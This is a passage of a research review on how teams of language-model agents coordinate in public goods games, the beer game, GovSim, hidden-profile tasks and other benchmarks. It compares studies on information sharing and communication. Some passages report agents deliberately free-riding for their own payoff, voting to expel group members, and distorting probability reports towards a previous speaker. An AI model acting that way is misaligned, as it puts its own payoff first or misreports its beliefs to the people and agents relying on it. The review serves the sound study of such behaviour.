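Every reasoning model (the o1 and o3-mini rows) contributed less than every non-reasoning model. o1-mini chose the group with sanctions 28% of the time, compared with more than 99% for Llama. The models that used sanctions preferred rewards, whereas the people in the earlier experiment punished more often than they rewarded.

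The agents' written reasons suggest why cooperation grew in some groups and collapsed in others. o1-mini argued, correctly, that without sanctions it would maximise its own payoff by contributing nothing, and the prompt gave it no other goal. Llama wrote about raising the group's earnings and influencing what others would do. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the explanations into types. Agents appealed to cooperation far more often in groups where cooperation grew than in groups where it collapsed. In the latter, they more often cited free-riding or the game's equilibrium.

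The paper's title attributes free-riding to reasoning, but the results don't isolate its effect, because the reasoning models differ from the ordinary ones in much more than whether they think at length. Within o3-mini, contributions were higher at higher reasoning settings, although the high setting had only one run, as did o1-preview. At the low and medium settings, o3-mini mostly contributed about 10 tokens regardless of what happened. This rigid pattern looks quite different from o1-mini's deliberate free-riding.

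### Why reasoning helped in the beer game

In Jiang and colleagues' beer game, by contrast, teams of reasoning models had lower costs than teams of ordinary models. A difference between the two games could explain this contrast, but the studies also used different models and prompts, so any explanation is an inference.

The beer game is hard to play well even for a selfish agent, and an agent that reasons better about its own costs tends to help the others too. In the public goods game, the selfish choice is easy to find and hurts the group, so an agent that reasons more carefully about its own payoff will contribute less unless it expects sanctions or cares about the others. When Jiang and colleagues upgraded a single stage above the retailer, the upgrade helped that stage but not the chain, which hints at the same conflict.

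GovSim falls between the two. Reasoning should help agents calculate the safe catch, but each can still gain by taking slightly more than its share. In Rehm's harshest version, where the lake shrinks until it can't feed all five agents, reasoning helped the group but harmed some of its members. The agents could propose laws and vote on them. Extended reasoning raised the share of runs that lasted 12 months without anyone starving from 2.5% to 27.5%. In all 11 successful runs with reasoning, the agents had voted to remove one or more members from the group.

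## Which information should the agents be given about one another?

In GovSim, every agent can see how much of the resource is left. In the beer game, only the retailer sees what customers buy, and no stage sees another's stock. A designer can provide this missing information without letting the agents talk, by adding figures to each agent's prompt. Doing so made the supply chain more stable in some experiments and less stable in others, and the results for stock data conflict.

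### What each figure could correct

| Information | What it could correct | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Current customer demand | Upstream stages mistake a customer's restocking for a change in demand | A single week may be unusual if demand is random |
| Demand history | An agent can't tell a lasting change from a one-off | An average lags behind a sudden change |
| Other stages' stock and backlog | An agent doesn't know whether its supplier can deliver, or why its customer is ordering so much | An empty shelf looks urgent even when plenty is on the way |
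| Pipeline inventory | An agent reorders goods that it or its customer has already ordered | The agent has more figures to combine and may count some goods twice |

The linear model of Long and colleagues shows how much shared demand could achieve. In the earlier example, with a target of three weeks' demand and λ = 0.2, each stage forecasts from the orders it receives. The factory's orders then have at least 46 times the variance of customer demand. Suppose every stage forecasts from customer demand instead. Its order becomes:

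order = last week's incoming order + 3 × change in the forecast of customer demand

Each stage still replaces what it has sold, but it no longer treats swings in a neighbour's orders as information about customer demand. The factory's orders now have only about 2.8 times the variance of customer demand.

Long and colleagues argue that sharing information mainly reduces the variation that comes from demand and leaves the agents' own random errors in place. In their model, sharing demand data would also stop the stages from amplifying those errors, so the part of the factory's variance due to decisions would fall from about 65 times the variance of one shock to 8 times. This assumes that the agents base their forecasts on the shared data, which a language model may not do.

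Stock data is harder to use. In week 7 of the first example, the forgetful retailer has an empty shelf and 28 cases on the way, and it orders 20 more. A wholesaler that sees only the empty shelf may conclude that the retailer badly needs beer and raise its own order. If it also sees the cases on the way, it can work out that the new order will bring the retailer to 48 cases in stock or on order, when 36 would be enough, and that the retailer's orders will soon fall sharply.

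### Customer demand and its history

Long and colleagues tested sharing demand information through an orchestrator, a component that has access to information about the whole chain and passes selected facts to the agents but makes no decisions. In one version, it gave every agent the current week's customer demand, which the retailer already knew but the other three stages did not. Without this information, the factory can't learn of the week 5 jump in demand until week 8, because each order takes a week to reach the next stage.

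System costs over 20 weeks fell for all four models:

| Model | No sharing | Current demand shared | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 | 4,383 | −38% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 2,080 | 1,559 | −25% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 1,765 | −18% |
| Small Qwen model | 728 | 678 | −7% |

Some of these gains may be due to chance. Long and colleagues don't report how much costs varied between runs in the games with shared demand. If costs varied by the same proportion of the mean as they did without sharing, the reductions for GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick would be hard to attribute to chance, but those for GPT-5 mini and the small Qwen model would be only about 1.7 and 1.1 standard errors.

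In another version, the orchestrator supplied five weeks of demand history and an analysis of its volatility. This cut GPT-4o mini's cost by 69%, to 2,171, about what GPT-5 mini achieved with no help. The more advanced models did worse with the history than with current demand alone. Long and colleagues suggest the extra material distracted these models, but give no costs for them.

The demand pattern is another possible explanation. Demand stays at eight cases after the jump in week 5, so from then on the latest figure is a perfect forecast. A five-week average lags behind, rising by 0.8 a week from 4.8 in week 5 to 8 in week 9. During those weeks, an agent that sees the history may also mistake the single jump for ongoing volatility and order safety stock it doesn't need.

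The same lag could have helped GPT-4o mini. A model that overreacts to every change benefits from a figure that moves slowly, just as slower forecasts reduce amplification in the linear model. If so, which of the two versions works better depends on the demand pattern as well as the model. When demand varies randomly from 0 to 8 cases, an average of several weeks is a better forecast than one week's figure, so the history might help strong models too. Long and colleagues tested the orchestrator only on the step pattern.

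### Other stages' stock

Jiang and colleagues gave every agent the stock and backlog of all four stages. Order variance fell in all four teams made up of a single model, and so did system cost:

| Players | Median order variance, without → with sharing | p (Mann–Whitney test) | System cost, without → with sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.7 → 11.1 | < 0.001 | 751 → 585 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.3 → 9.5 | 0.042 | 487 → 407 |
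| GPT-4.1 | 23.1 → 20.7 | 0.044 | 642 → 586 |
| GPT-5 | 13.9 → 11.9 | 0.018 | 567 → 412 |
| People, University of Texas at Dallas | 20.5 → 17.6 | 0.221 | not given |
| People, University of Wisconsin–Madison | 30.9 → 19.8 | 0.048 | not given |

The Mann–Whitney test measures whether values in one group tend to be larger than in the other, so a few extreme players can't determine the result. For GPT-5, much of the benefit came from avoiding extremes. Its median variance fell by only 14%, but its mean variance fell from 31.4 to 13.7.

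Three of the four p-values for language models are close to the usual threshold of 0.05, and they may overstate the evidence. Jiang and colleagues' DeepSeek averages fit their p-values only if each of the 128 agents counts as a separate observation, but the four agents in a chain react to one another's orders.

Jiang and colleagues shared no pipeline figures from other stages, and the agents still neglected the pipeline, so something else must have made the orders steadier. The agents may have learned when a supplier was short of stock, or responded to the sharing prompt's request for "globally optimal" decisions.

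Wang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs for Supply Chain Management*, gave each agent much less: the stock, backlog and lead time of its immediate supplier. Demand was again random, from 0 to 8 cases, and only the retailer knew the distribution. They also varied the agents' attitude to risk. The table shows how many times order variance was amplified at each stage, apparently relative to customer demand:

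| Stage | Risk-neutral, without → with sharing | Risk-seeking, without → with sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 0.93 → 0.78 | 1.46 → 2.38 |
| Wholesaler | 4.79 → 0.78 | 6.13 → 9.27 |
| Distributor | 13.80 → 4.53 | 20.37 → 19.94 |
| Factory | 109.06 → 6.34 | 246.15 → 112.47 |

For risk-neutral agents, a view of one neighbour removed most of the amplification. Amplification fell by an even larger proportion for risk-averse agents, which over-ordered to avoid running out. It dropped from about 54,000 to 378 at the factory, but their orders remained extremely erratic. Risk-seeking agents, which keep little stock and accept shortages, ordered less steadily than before at the two stages nearest the customer. One possible reason is that an agent that sees a well-stocked supplier relies on it and runs its own stock down further, then has to order in bursts.

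### When steadier orders are not better orders

In AIM-Bench, Zhao and colleagues also gave agents information about their partners. Qwen-2.5-72B's two bullwhip ratios fell from 13.78 to 4.45 and from 23.07 to 10.73. GPT-4o's ratio fell almost to zero, but Zhao and colleagues consider this a problem because the model had begun to copy its partners' actions. They report no significance tests for either model.

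A ratio near zero means that upstream orders hardly changed, which copying alone doesn't fully explain. A stage that repeats its customer's order each week has a ratio of about 1, because its orders vary as much as the ones it receives. The agents may have copied one another until they all settled on the same number.

A chain like that can score very well on a measure of variance. Suppose all four stages in the classic game order four cases every week, even after demand doubles. Their orders have no variance, but by week 20 the retailer owes its customers 52 cases and the backlog is still growing.

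A short game may not penalise an unresponsive chain much, because overreacting costs more at first. With the usual starting stock of 12 cases per stage, the unresponsive chain would cost 754 over 20 weeks. Of the models that Long and colleagues ran without help, only the small Qwen model had a lower cost, at 728. An experiment on shared information therefore needs to report backlog alongside cost and variance.

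### Why the results for stock data conflict

Long and colleagues also had the orchestrator share stock and pipeline data. They report that sharing these data had limited benefits and often made the bullwhip effect worse, which is nearly the opposite of what Jiang and colleagues found. They give no costs or variances for this condition and don't say which models it affected.

The choice of outcome measure doesn't explain the disagreement. In Jiang and colleagues' games, sharing information reduced both order variability and costs, so it helped on either measure, and the harm that Long and colleagues describe is to the orders themselves. The measure could still matter slightly, because a bullwhip ratio can rise while order variance falls at every stage, if the variance falls most at the retailer.

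Whether the agents knew the demand distribution doesn't explain it either, because the printed prompts in both studies leave the distribution out. The demand patterns do differ, though. When demand doubles permanently, stock runs down along the whole chain, and an agent that can see this happening may be more likely to over-order than one that sees ordinary random variation. Neither team tried the other's demand pattern, so this is a guess.

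The models differ as well, and here there is direct evidence. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* repeats Croson and Donohue's experiment on 11 models, with 11 chains per condition and 48 weeks per game. In the sharing condition, every agent saw the inventory position of all four stages, defined as stock plus pipeline. The test was one-sided, so a small p-value means that sharing lowered order variance:

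| Model | p for a fall in variance |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | < 0.001 |
| GPT-3.5 | < 0.001 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.13 |
| GPT-4 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.99 |

The paper treats the last three results as a failure to find an effect, but p-values this close to 1 in a one-sided test suggest that sharing information increased variance. A test for a rise in variance would give p-values of about 0.04 for GPT-4 and 0.01 for Qwen2.5-32B. The test statistic for Qwen2.5-32B implies that the agent with shared information had the more variable orders in about three-quarters of comparisons. So the same figures, in the same game, made orders less variable for some models and more variable for others. This supports Long and colleagues' warning, although GPT-4o mini, a model they also used, benefited most clearly.

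The effect of sharing also missed the paper's 1% significance threshold for DeepSeek-V3, the model for which Jiang and colleagues found their strongest effect. The paper lists nine of the 11 models as missing this threshold, including Llama 3.3 70B, which contradicts the p-value of 0.004 it reports for that model elsewhere.

Part of this gap comes from the stricter threshold and the smaller number of games. At a 1% threshold, only one of Jiang and colleagues' four teams would have passed. The two experiments also varied different things. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, the agents aimed to minimise the team's cost with or without sharing, so only the information changed. In Jiang and colleagues' games, the instruction changed too, and that change may account for some of the benefit.

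The data thus rule out the outcome measure as the main explanation and show that the model matters, but they can't separate the effects of the prompt, the demand pattern and the choice between backlog and pipeline figures. The case for sharing current demand is stronger than the case for sharing stock data. Sharing current demand lowered average cost for every model tested, though in only one study and with one demand pattern. Stock data can make orders worse, so anyone building such a system needs to test it with their particular model and prompt.

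### Sharing between two firms

Firms often don't want to show their stock to everyone in a supply chain. *LLM Based Agents in Supply Chain Games* tests information sharing between only two neighbouring firms: the retailer and wholesaler, the wholesaler and distributor, or the distributor and factory. Teams of DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen2.5-32B or Llama 3.1 8B played 32 games of 20 weeks under each of these arrangements, as well as with full sharing and with none.

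Sharing information lowered order variance significantly in every case, and the paper reports that sharing between a single pair of agents helped about as much as full sharing. This is plausible for a pair near the customer, since steadier orders from the wholesaler also help the two stages above it. It is more surprising for the distributor and factory, which still receive any swings in orders that the lower stages produce.

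The paper gives no variances for partial and full sharing side by side, so the size of any remaining gap is unclear. The results may also be "comparable" because full sharing helped only modestly, leaving little for partial sharing to miss. The result for Qwen2.5-32B adds to the conflicting findings on stock data. Sharing made this model's orders steadier here but apparently less steady in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, so the model alone can't explain the difference.

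In another experiment, the two firms that shared information also received a stronger model, while the other two kept Llama 3.1 8B. The spread of order variance in these mixed teams closely matched that of a team of only Qwen agents. This suggests that a chain could improve without every firm taking part, although the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the stronger models from that of sharing.

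### Supplying the calculation instead of more facts

An agent can have all the facts and still lack the figure it needs. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Goal Assignment for Path Planning using Large Language Models* (Ismayilov, Wen and colleagues, 2025), two to six agents on a 20-by-20 grid with obstacles divided up the goals, one per agent, to minimise the time until the last agent arrived. Each agent ranked the goals, and a fixed rule settled conflicts in favour of the lower-numbered agent. The agents saw one another's provisional choices but did not discuss them.

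A good choice of goal depends on how far the other agents are from each goal. Suppose agent 1 is two steps from goal A and three from goal B, while agent 2 is three steps from A and nine from B. If agent 1 takes A, the nearer goal, agent 2 needs nine steps to reach B. If agent 1 takes B instead, both agents reach their goals in three steps.

Every agent could already see the full map, including the positions of the others. In some runs, the prompt also contained a table of the distance from each agent to each goal. The averages over 100 random grids were:

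| Method | Steps until the last agent arrives |
|---|---|
| Best possible assignment | 13.93 |
| GPT-4.1 with distance table, ranking again at every step | 15.12 |
| GPT-4.1 with distance table, ranking once | 15.50 |
| GPT-4.1 without distance table, ranking again at every step | 17.67 |
| Each agent takes the nearest free goal | 17.93 |
| Random assignment | 20.54 |

Without the table, GPT-4.1 did barely better than the nearest-goal rule. Adding the table closed about two-thirds of the gap to the best possible assignment. The agents could have worked out everything in the table from the map, so the gain came from sparing them the calculation. Ranking again at every step gave the agents fresh information as they moved, but added much less.

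GovSim's universalization line had a similar effect, since it gave agents the size of the safe catch when they could already see the stock. The volatility analysis that helped GPT-4o mini in the beer game may have worked the same way, but it was provided together with the demand history, so their effects can't be separated.

Sharing inventory positions had mixed results, so not every calculated figure helps. In the grid task, the team's score is the longest distance any agent travels, so an agent given the distances can compare assignments directly. In the beer game, a wholesaler that learns the distributor's inventory position still has to work out what it implies for its own order. The wholesaler's own inventory position would be the closest equivalent to the distance table, because the wholesaler can subtract it from a target to get an order.

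## Why do agents that can talk still fail to combine what they know?

An orchestrator can only pass on the facts that its designer thought to include. Agents that can talk could ask one another for whatever they need, but several things then have to go right. Suppose a wholesaler in the beer game receives an order for 20 cases from a retailer whose customers want only eight:

1. Notice: the wholesaler has to realise that the retailer knows something it doesn't, namely what customers bought.
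2. Ask or tell: the wholesaler has to ask for that figure, or the retailer has to volunteer it.
3. Believe: the wholesaler has to give the answer the right weight against what the order seems to say.
4. Combine: it has to work out what demand of eight cases means for its own stock and pipeline.
5. Act together: the two agents' orders have to fit each other in the weeks that follow.

Experiments on other tasks have found failures at every one of these steps, and the step that fails most depends on the task.

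### Facts that mislead until someone shares them

Psychologists study noticing and telling with the hidden profile task. Every member of a group receives the same facts, which favour a wrong answer. Each member also receives private facts, which reveal the right answer once the group puts them together. Nobody tells the members that their information differs.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, gave such tasks to language models. In one of them, four village leaders must choose where to evacuate:

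- All four know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels with supplies, and that East Town, through a tunnel, offers shelter and volunteers. North Hill has only a school without privacy, and a mudslide blocks the walking trails to it, though not the driveway.
- Leader 1 knows that the river is just below the bridge.
- Leader 2 knows that a dam upstream is about to release water.
- Leader 3 knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
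- Leader 4 knows that a massive fire is blocking the truck.

The shared facts make North Hill look like the worst choice, and no private fact changes that by itself. A river below the bridge even sounds like good news. But the first two private facts together mean the bridge will flood, and the other two mean the tunnel is blocked, which leaves only North Hill.

Li and colleagues ran three scenarios of this kind with GPT-4.1 and with groups of four people. The scores are the share of group members who chose the right answer:

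| Players | Divided facts, before discussion | Divided facts, after discussion | Every fact from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.008 | 0.233 | 0.733 |
| People | 0.125 | 0.385 | 0.604 |

GPT-4.1 did better than people when it had every fact, but worse when it had to get them from a discussion. Discussion closed 31% of the gap for GPT-4.1 and 54% for people. After discussion, GPT-4.1's agents scored below 0.333, the score expected from guessing at random among the three places.

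Agents can score this low even if each one only occasionally fails to mention what it knows. If four agents each independently mention their private fact in 75% of discussions, all four facts are mentioned in only 0.75⁴, or 32%, of discussions. Multiplying by 0.733 gives 0.23, almost exactly the observed score. The match may be a coincidence, because real discussions are less regular than this calculation assumes, but the calculation shows how demanding the task is.

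Li and colleagues built a benchmark of 65 tasks and tested 15 models. Average accuracy was 30.1% when the facts were divided among agents who then discussed them, and 80.7% when a single agent had every fact. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in groups, with 67.1% after discussion. A model's accuracy with every fact didn't predict its accuracy in groups, where the GPT-5 variants did not clearly beat GPT-4.1 mini. Most of the tasks were generated with a prompt requiring that the answer become uncertain if any one private fact is missing, which is a stricter condition than teams usually face.

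### Getting agents to disclose

Several changes to the discussion help show where the failure occurs. On the three original scenarios, telling GPT-4.1 agents that others might have different information raised the score from 0.233 to 0.367. Telling them to share everything they knew raised it to 0.467. In a further test on 18 tasks, where a program posted all of each agent's facts in the first round, GPT-4.1 scored 0.926 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.982.

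The agents' failure to notice the difference explains part of the problem, but less than their failure to tell each other what they know. Combining the facts is not a serious obstacle in these tasks. It is less clear why about half the gap remained when agents were told directly to share. The prompt limits each message to one or two sentences, which may have led agents to leave facts out.

Longer discussions did not reliably help. GPT-4.1 scored 0.108 with five rounds, 0.233 with 15 and 0.133 with 20, though the drop between 15 and 20 rounds could be chance. Telling one of the four agents to disagree with the others raised GPT-4.1's score to 0.492 but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 0.889 to 0.306. Dissent seems to help groups that agree too early and disrupt groups that already share information well.

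A more structured discussion gave better results. For two rounds, each agent stated one or two relevant facts and one reason the leading option might be wrong. Each then summed up the evidence and voted. On the 18 tasks, three models scored between 0.73 and 0.80, compared with less than 0.18 in ordinary discussion.

That comparison probably exaggerates the gain. In ordinary discussion, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.173 on the 18 tasks but 0.550 on the full benchmark. The 18 tasks include the three scenarios on which it apparently scored 0.889, so it would have to average about 0.03 on the other 15. That is very unlikely, because Li and colleagues drew those 15 at random. The ordinary discussions in this test may have been shorter or differed in some other way. The high final scores are better evidence than the size of the improvement.

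### When the facts arrive and the answer is still wrong

In other tasks the agents know from the start that they have to pool their data. *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) split a dataset among 2 to 100 agents, each of which had to submit an answer for the whole dataset. The agents could use direct messages, broadcasts or shared files, depending on the condition. Over 1,620 experiments, the average share of agents with the right answer was 36.9% for DeepSeek-V3.1, 16.9% for GPT-OSS-120B and 8.2% for Qwen3-Next-80B.

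The tasks are much easier for one agent that has all the data. These are GPT-OSS-120B's success rates on the simplest type of task, such as finding the largest number, and the hardest, such as sorting the whole dataset:

| Team size | Simplest tasks, one agent → team | Hardest tasks, one agent → team |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7% → 82.0% | 80.0% → 41.0% |
| 10 | 76.7% → 51.3% | 60.0% → 9.0% |
| 50 | 33.3% → 18.0% | 26.7% → 0% |

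(The dataset grows with the team, so the single agent also does worse further down.)

The failures that Liu and colleagues logged only partly support their conclusion that agents exchange information actively but fail to integrate it. They classified about 300 runs, roughly half of them successful, and a run could have more than one fault. In 112 runs, agents submitted an answer before hearing from enough of the others, which is a failure to gather information. For example, one agent in a team of 100 answered after contacting 28 others. In 90 runs the agents ended with different answers, and in 86 an agent had all the data but calculated wrongly. Only the last of these faults is clearly a failure to combine information.

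Qwen3-Next-80B agents hardly communicated. Their two-agent teams averaged about one successful message per run across both agents, although each agent needed the other's data.

Liu and colleagues also report that leaders who emerge without instruction hurt performance on the hardest tasks. Agents tend to send everything to one member, which is the best arrangement for finding the largest number, but when the team has to sort the whole dataset, that member receives more than it can process. This explanation is plausible, but the main text gives no success rates for teams with and without a leader. A team might also turn to a leader because its other attempts to coordinate have failed, in which case the leader would be a result of the team's difficulties rather than their cause.

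A benchmark from July 2026 separates the cost of divided information from the effect of discussion. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, tested seven models on 180 tasks in which agents jointly plan a menu or allocate work. A score of 100 is the best possible decision, and a decision that breaks a constraint scores 0. On the allocation tasks, four models also discussed the problem with every agent seeing everything:

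| Model | Divided information, discussion | Full information, one agent answers once | Full information, discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 80.3 | 91.7 | 95.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.5 | 79.8 | 87.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 60.1 | 58.5 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.7 | 40.5 | 55.0 |

Dividing the information among agents lowered scores by 5 to 34 points (the difference between the first and last columns). When every agent had all the information, discussion raised scores by 4 to 21 points over a single agent. For GLM-4.7 and GPT-4.1 mini, this gain was larger than the loss, so a team with divided information did at least as well as a single agent that had all of it.

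Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to agents reflecting and correcting errors. But they gave the single agent only one attempt and turned off the models' extended reasoning. A single agent that could revise its answer several times would be a fairer comparison.

Models differed widely on the menu tasks. When the information was numerical, GPT-5.1 scored 95.6 in discussion and GPT-4.1 mini scored 12.1, although both scored about 95 as a single agent with full information. When guests' preferences were only partially described, in words, GPT-5.1's score fell to 56.0. Only 60% of its menus were valid, but those averaged about 93, so nearly all the loss came from invalid menus, which scored zero.

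The clearest case of agents failing after they finish talking also comes from GPT-5.1. In one condition, the agents could call a solver that finds the best allocation based on an agent's own estimate of the situation. The solver's final proposals would have scored 96.7 on average, so GPT-5.1 had gathered nearly all the information it needed. Its actual decisions scored 76.1 and never matched the solver's proposal exactly.

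### Is a proposed action enough?

Agents can keep messages short by exchanging only what they propose to do. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, October 2026) shows that such messages can leave out exactly what the other agent needs. Its smallest example works like a machine with two valves, where Alice tests one and Bob tests the other. They should run the machine unless both valves are stuck. Suppose the probability that both are stuck is 22%, and the probability of each of the other three combinations is 26%.

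If Alice's valve works, running is certainly right. If it is stuck, running is still right with probability 0.26 ÷ 0.48, or 54%. Alice proposes running in both cases, so Bob learns nothing from the proposal. Bob reasons the same way, so they run the machine even when both valves are stuck. If Alice instead reports a probability of 54%, Bob knows that Alice's valve is stuck and can make the right choice every time.

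Talking for longer doesn't necessarily help. In Shi and colleagues' general model, there is a row of hidden values b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Alice sees the odd-numbered ones and Bob the even-numbered ones. The probability that action 1 is right, rather than action 0, is:

½ + α₁b₁ + α₂b₁b₂ + α₃b₁b₂b₃ + …

They prove that if α₁ is larger than α₂, every proposed action just repeats what b₁ suggests. With probabilities, each message adds one more term of the formula. Take weights of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, and values of +1, −1 and +1:

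| Speaker | Message if they exchange probabilities of action 1 | Message if they exchange proposed actions |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.70 | Action 1 |
| Bob | 0.55 | Action 1 |
| Alice | 0.45 | Action 1 |

Alice can work out from 0.55 that Bob's value is −1, so she correctly switches to action 0. When the two share proposed actions instead, they stay with action 1. At these weights, the pair ends up choosing the less likely action in a quarter of all cases.

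The proof assumes that agents report their probabilities accurately, but language models often lean towards what the previous speaker said. Suppose Bob's honest answer is 0.55, but he adds 0.8 times Alice's lean of 0.20 and reports 0.71. Alice knows that an honest answer would be either 0.55 or 0.85. The report is closer to 0.85, so she infers the wrong value for b₂ and becomes 95% sure of action 1. Alice could easily undo the distortion if she knew how Bob's past reports had compared with the truth. This correction is a form of calibration, which adjusts reports so that events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time.

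Shi and colleagues used 6-by-6 mazes to test whether two agents do better when they state probabilities instead of proposing moves. Each agent saw half the cells, they exchanged messages for up to four rounds before each move, and one wrong move ended the attempt. Stating probabilities helped GPT-4.1 mini slightly but was no better than proposing moves for GPT-5, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini. When a small network trained on 100 other mazes corrected the probabilities, the success rate after four rounds of messages at least doubled for all four models.

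Some of this gain has little to do with communication. The correct move was down or right 97% of the time, so the network could help just by discouraging the other two moves. For GPT-5.4 nano, a crude rule that did only this worked about as well. GPT-5 gained slightly more from the trained network than from the rule.

Agents did worst when their messages were unrestricted. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 nano almost never finished a maze when each agent received the other's full reply, although GPT-5.4 nano solved more than 85% of the mazes alone with the full map. An agent could have copied its 18 visible cells into a message, but the prompt's instruction to hurry may have discouraged this.

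Sharing proposed actions is therefore not always enough for agents to combine what they know, but sharing probabilities instead helps only if the probabilities are reliable. Orders in the beer game have a similar weakness, because they don't show what customers bought.

### Good messages, poor teamwork

Clear and informative messages can still produce a bad plan. In *CRAFT* (Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy, 2026), three directors each see one wall of a block structure and tell a builder what to do. The builder sees the board but not the target. Nath and colleagues tried 15 models as directors, always with GPT-4o mini as the builder, on 20 structures with 20 turns each. They scored progress from 0 to 1 by how closely the result matched the target.

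Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 0.675, but the small Mistral-7B came second with 0.631, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached only 0.285. The seven proprietary models averaged 0.387, while the eight open-weight models averaged 0.525. Yet an automated grader rated the proprietary models higher for both their reasoning about the blocks (0.83 against 0.66) and their messages (0.64 against 0.50).

Nath and colleagues trace much of the difference to what they call correction spirals. Directors in the weaker teams kept asking the builder to remove blocks, often before there were any mistakes to fix. Each director sees a different wall, so three directors can object to three different blocks, and the builder uses up its turns removing blocks. Across the 15 models, excess removals account for 61% of the variation in progress.

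Another possible explanation is that, each turn, a program gives the builder up to five moves that are certain to bring the structure closer to the target. A vague message leaves the builder free to pick one of them, while a precise but mistaken message can lead it to do something else. Directors that communicate poorly could therefore do well. Games in which the builder received no messages would show how much the directors contribute.

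### Seeing, sharing and predicting

Agents can also coordinate by watching each other. The other October paper, Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026), in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, tests this with a simulated person and a robot that do household tasks together. Each has its own copy of the same model, and they send no messages. Szlatincsán and colleagues turned three things on and off independently:

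- Seeing: while both agents are in the same room, each sees what the other is doing, such as picking up an apple. It also receives the other's current view of the objects.
- Sharing: when the agents meet, a program merges everything they know about objects, without saying who supplied what.
- Predicting: each agent must predict the other's next action before it chooses its own.

The table gives the success rate over 1,000 tasks and, in the first four columns of results, the average number of simulation steps:

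| Model | Neither | Sharing | Seeing | Both | Both, plus predicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9%, 4,214 | 54.3%, 4,914 | 58.8%, 4,022 | 62.3%, 3,781 | 57.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0%, 3,056 | 76.9%, 3,041 | 76.2%, 3,425 | 77.5%, 3,095 | 72.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 80.4%, 4,118 | 79.9%, 3,081 | 81.2%, 3,193 | 81.1%, 2,911 | 78.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 82.3%, 3,857 | 82.2%, 2,951 | 83.6%, 3,112 | 82.4%, 2,794 | 80.0% |

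Each figure comes from a single run of the 1,000 tasks, so differences of one or two points mean little. For Gemini and DeepSeek, sharing cut the time by about a quarter without changing the success rate. Seeing the partner reduced unnecessary work for all four models; for DeepSeek, it fell from 38% to 28% of actions.

Sharing alone made the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, perform worse. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that when objects appeared elsewhere in its records, the model couldn't tell that its partner had moved them. They did not test this, but labelling each fact with its source would be a simple way to do so. As with stock data in the beer game, the same information helped some models and harmed another.

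Agents prompted to predict their partner's next action succeeded less often in 15 of 16 comparisons. They mentioned their partners far more often, but even the best model predicted the type of action correctly only about 35% of the time. An agent that wrongly expects its partner to fetch the plates may not fetch them itself. The prediction prompt was also longer and described the partner's possible actions, so predicting may not be the only cause of the lower success rate. In Yuan and colleagues' fishing game, however, agents that predicted one another's actions did slightly better than agents that didn't.

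Agents running Llama models finished 43% sooner when both always had the location of every object in the house. However, they still duplicated each other's work, and between 86% and 94% of the unnecessary work remained.

### From one answer to many rounds

A long conversation doesn't make a task sequential in the sense used here, because talking leaves the situation unchanged. Three of the six tasks end in a single decision:

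| Task | What the agents do | Sequential? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden profile | Talk, then vote once | No |
| Silo-Bench | Exchange data, then each submit one answer | No |
| Menus and work allocation | Talk, then make one joint decision | No |
| CRAFT | Three direct, and one builds over 20 turns | Yes, but only the builder acts |
| Maze | Talk, then make one joint move, repeatedly | Yes, but the agents never act separately |
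| Household tasks | Both act at the same time, without messages | Yes |

None of them combines conversation with separate actions whose effects arrive late, as a beer game with messages would.

The failure to mention private facts probably carries over to sequential decision tasks, because it happens before anyone acts. A retailer that fails to report customer demand makes the same mistake as a village leader who doesn't mention the dam. The difficulty of sorting a dataset split among 50 agents is less relevant, because a wholesaler that knows customer demand needs only a little arithmetic to use it.

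Leaving out a fact may have quite different effects in a vote and in a task with many rounds. In a vote, the missing fact can't be recovered afterwards. Over many rounds, an agent can notice from its growing stock that it has misunderstood something, and ask the next week. But if orders take three weeks to arrive, it may place several more bad ones before it sees the evidence. Facts can also go out of date. The village leaders have to mention the dam only once, but a retailer's stock changes every week, so its agent would have to keep reporting it.

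## Does stating a decision rule in the prompt improve the agents' choices?

A wholesaler that knows customer demand, its own stock and everything it has on order still has to turn those figures into an order. A designer can leave that step to the model or put guidance for it in the prompt. Suppose the agent is the forgetful retailer from the first example in week 7, with an empty shelf, no backlog and 28 cases on the way:

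| Kind of guidance | Example | What the agent still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Minimise holding and backlog costs | Find a policy and apply it |
| Heuristic | Don't order too much at once | Decide how much is too much |
| Exact formula | Order 36 minus the inventory position | Calculate 36 − 28 and order 8 |
| Way of reasoning | Check your first answer before you commit to it | Find a policy, apply it and check the result |

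Only the formula determines exactly how much to order, and an agent can apply it only if it has every input. Long and colleagues' basic prompt doesn't show the retailer its whole pipeline, so the retailer couldn't apply the formula even if it knew it.

### The InvAgent prompt

In an early test, *InvAgent*, Quan and Liu (2024) had GPT-4 run all four stages of a supply chain for 12 rounds, with no training or worked examples. In most of their settings, goods take two rounds to arrive. Each unit in stock or backlog costs 1 per round. Orders reach the supplier at once, so the delays are shorter than in the classic beer game.

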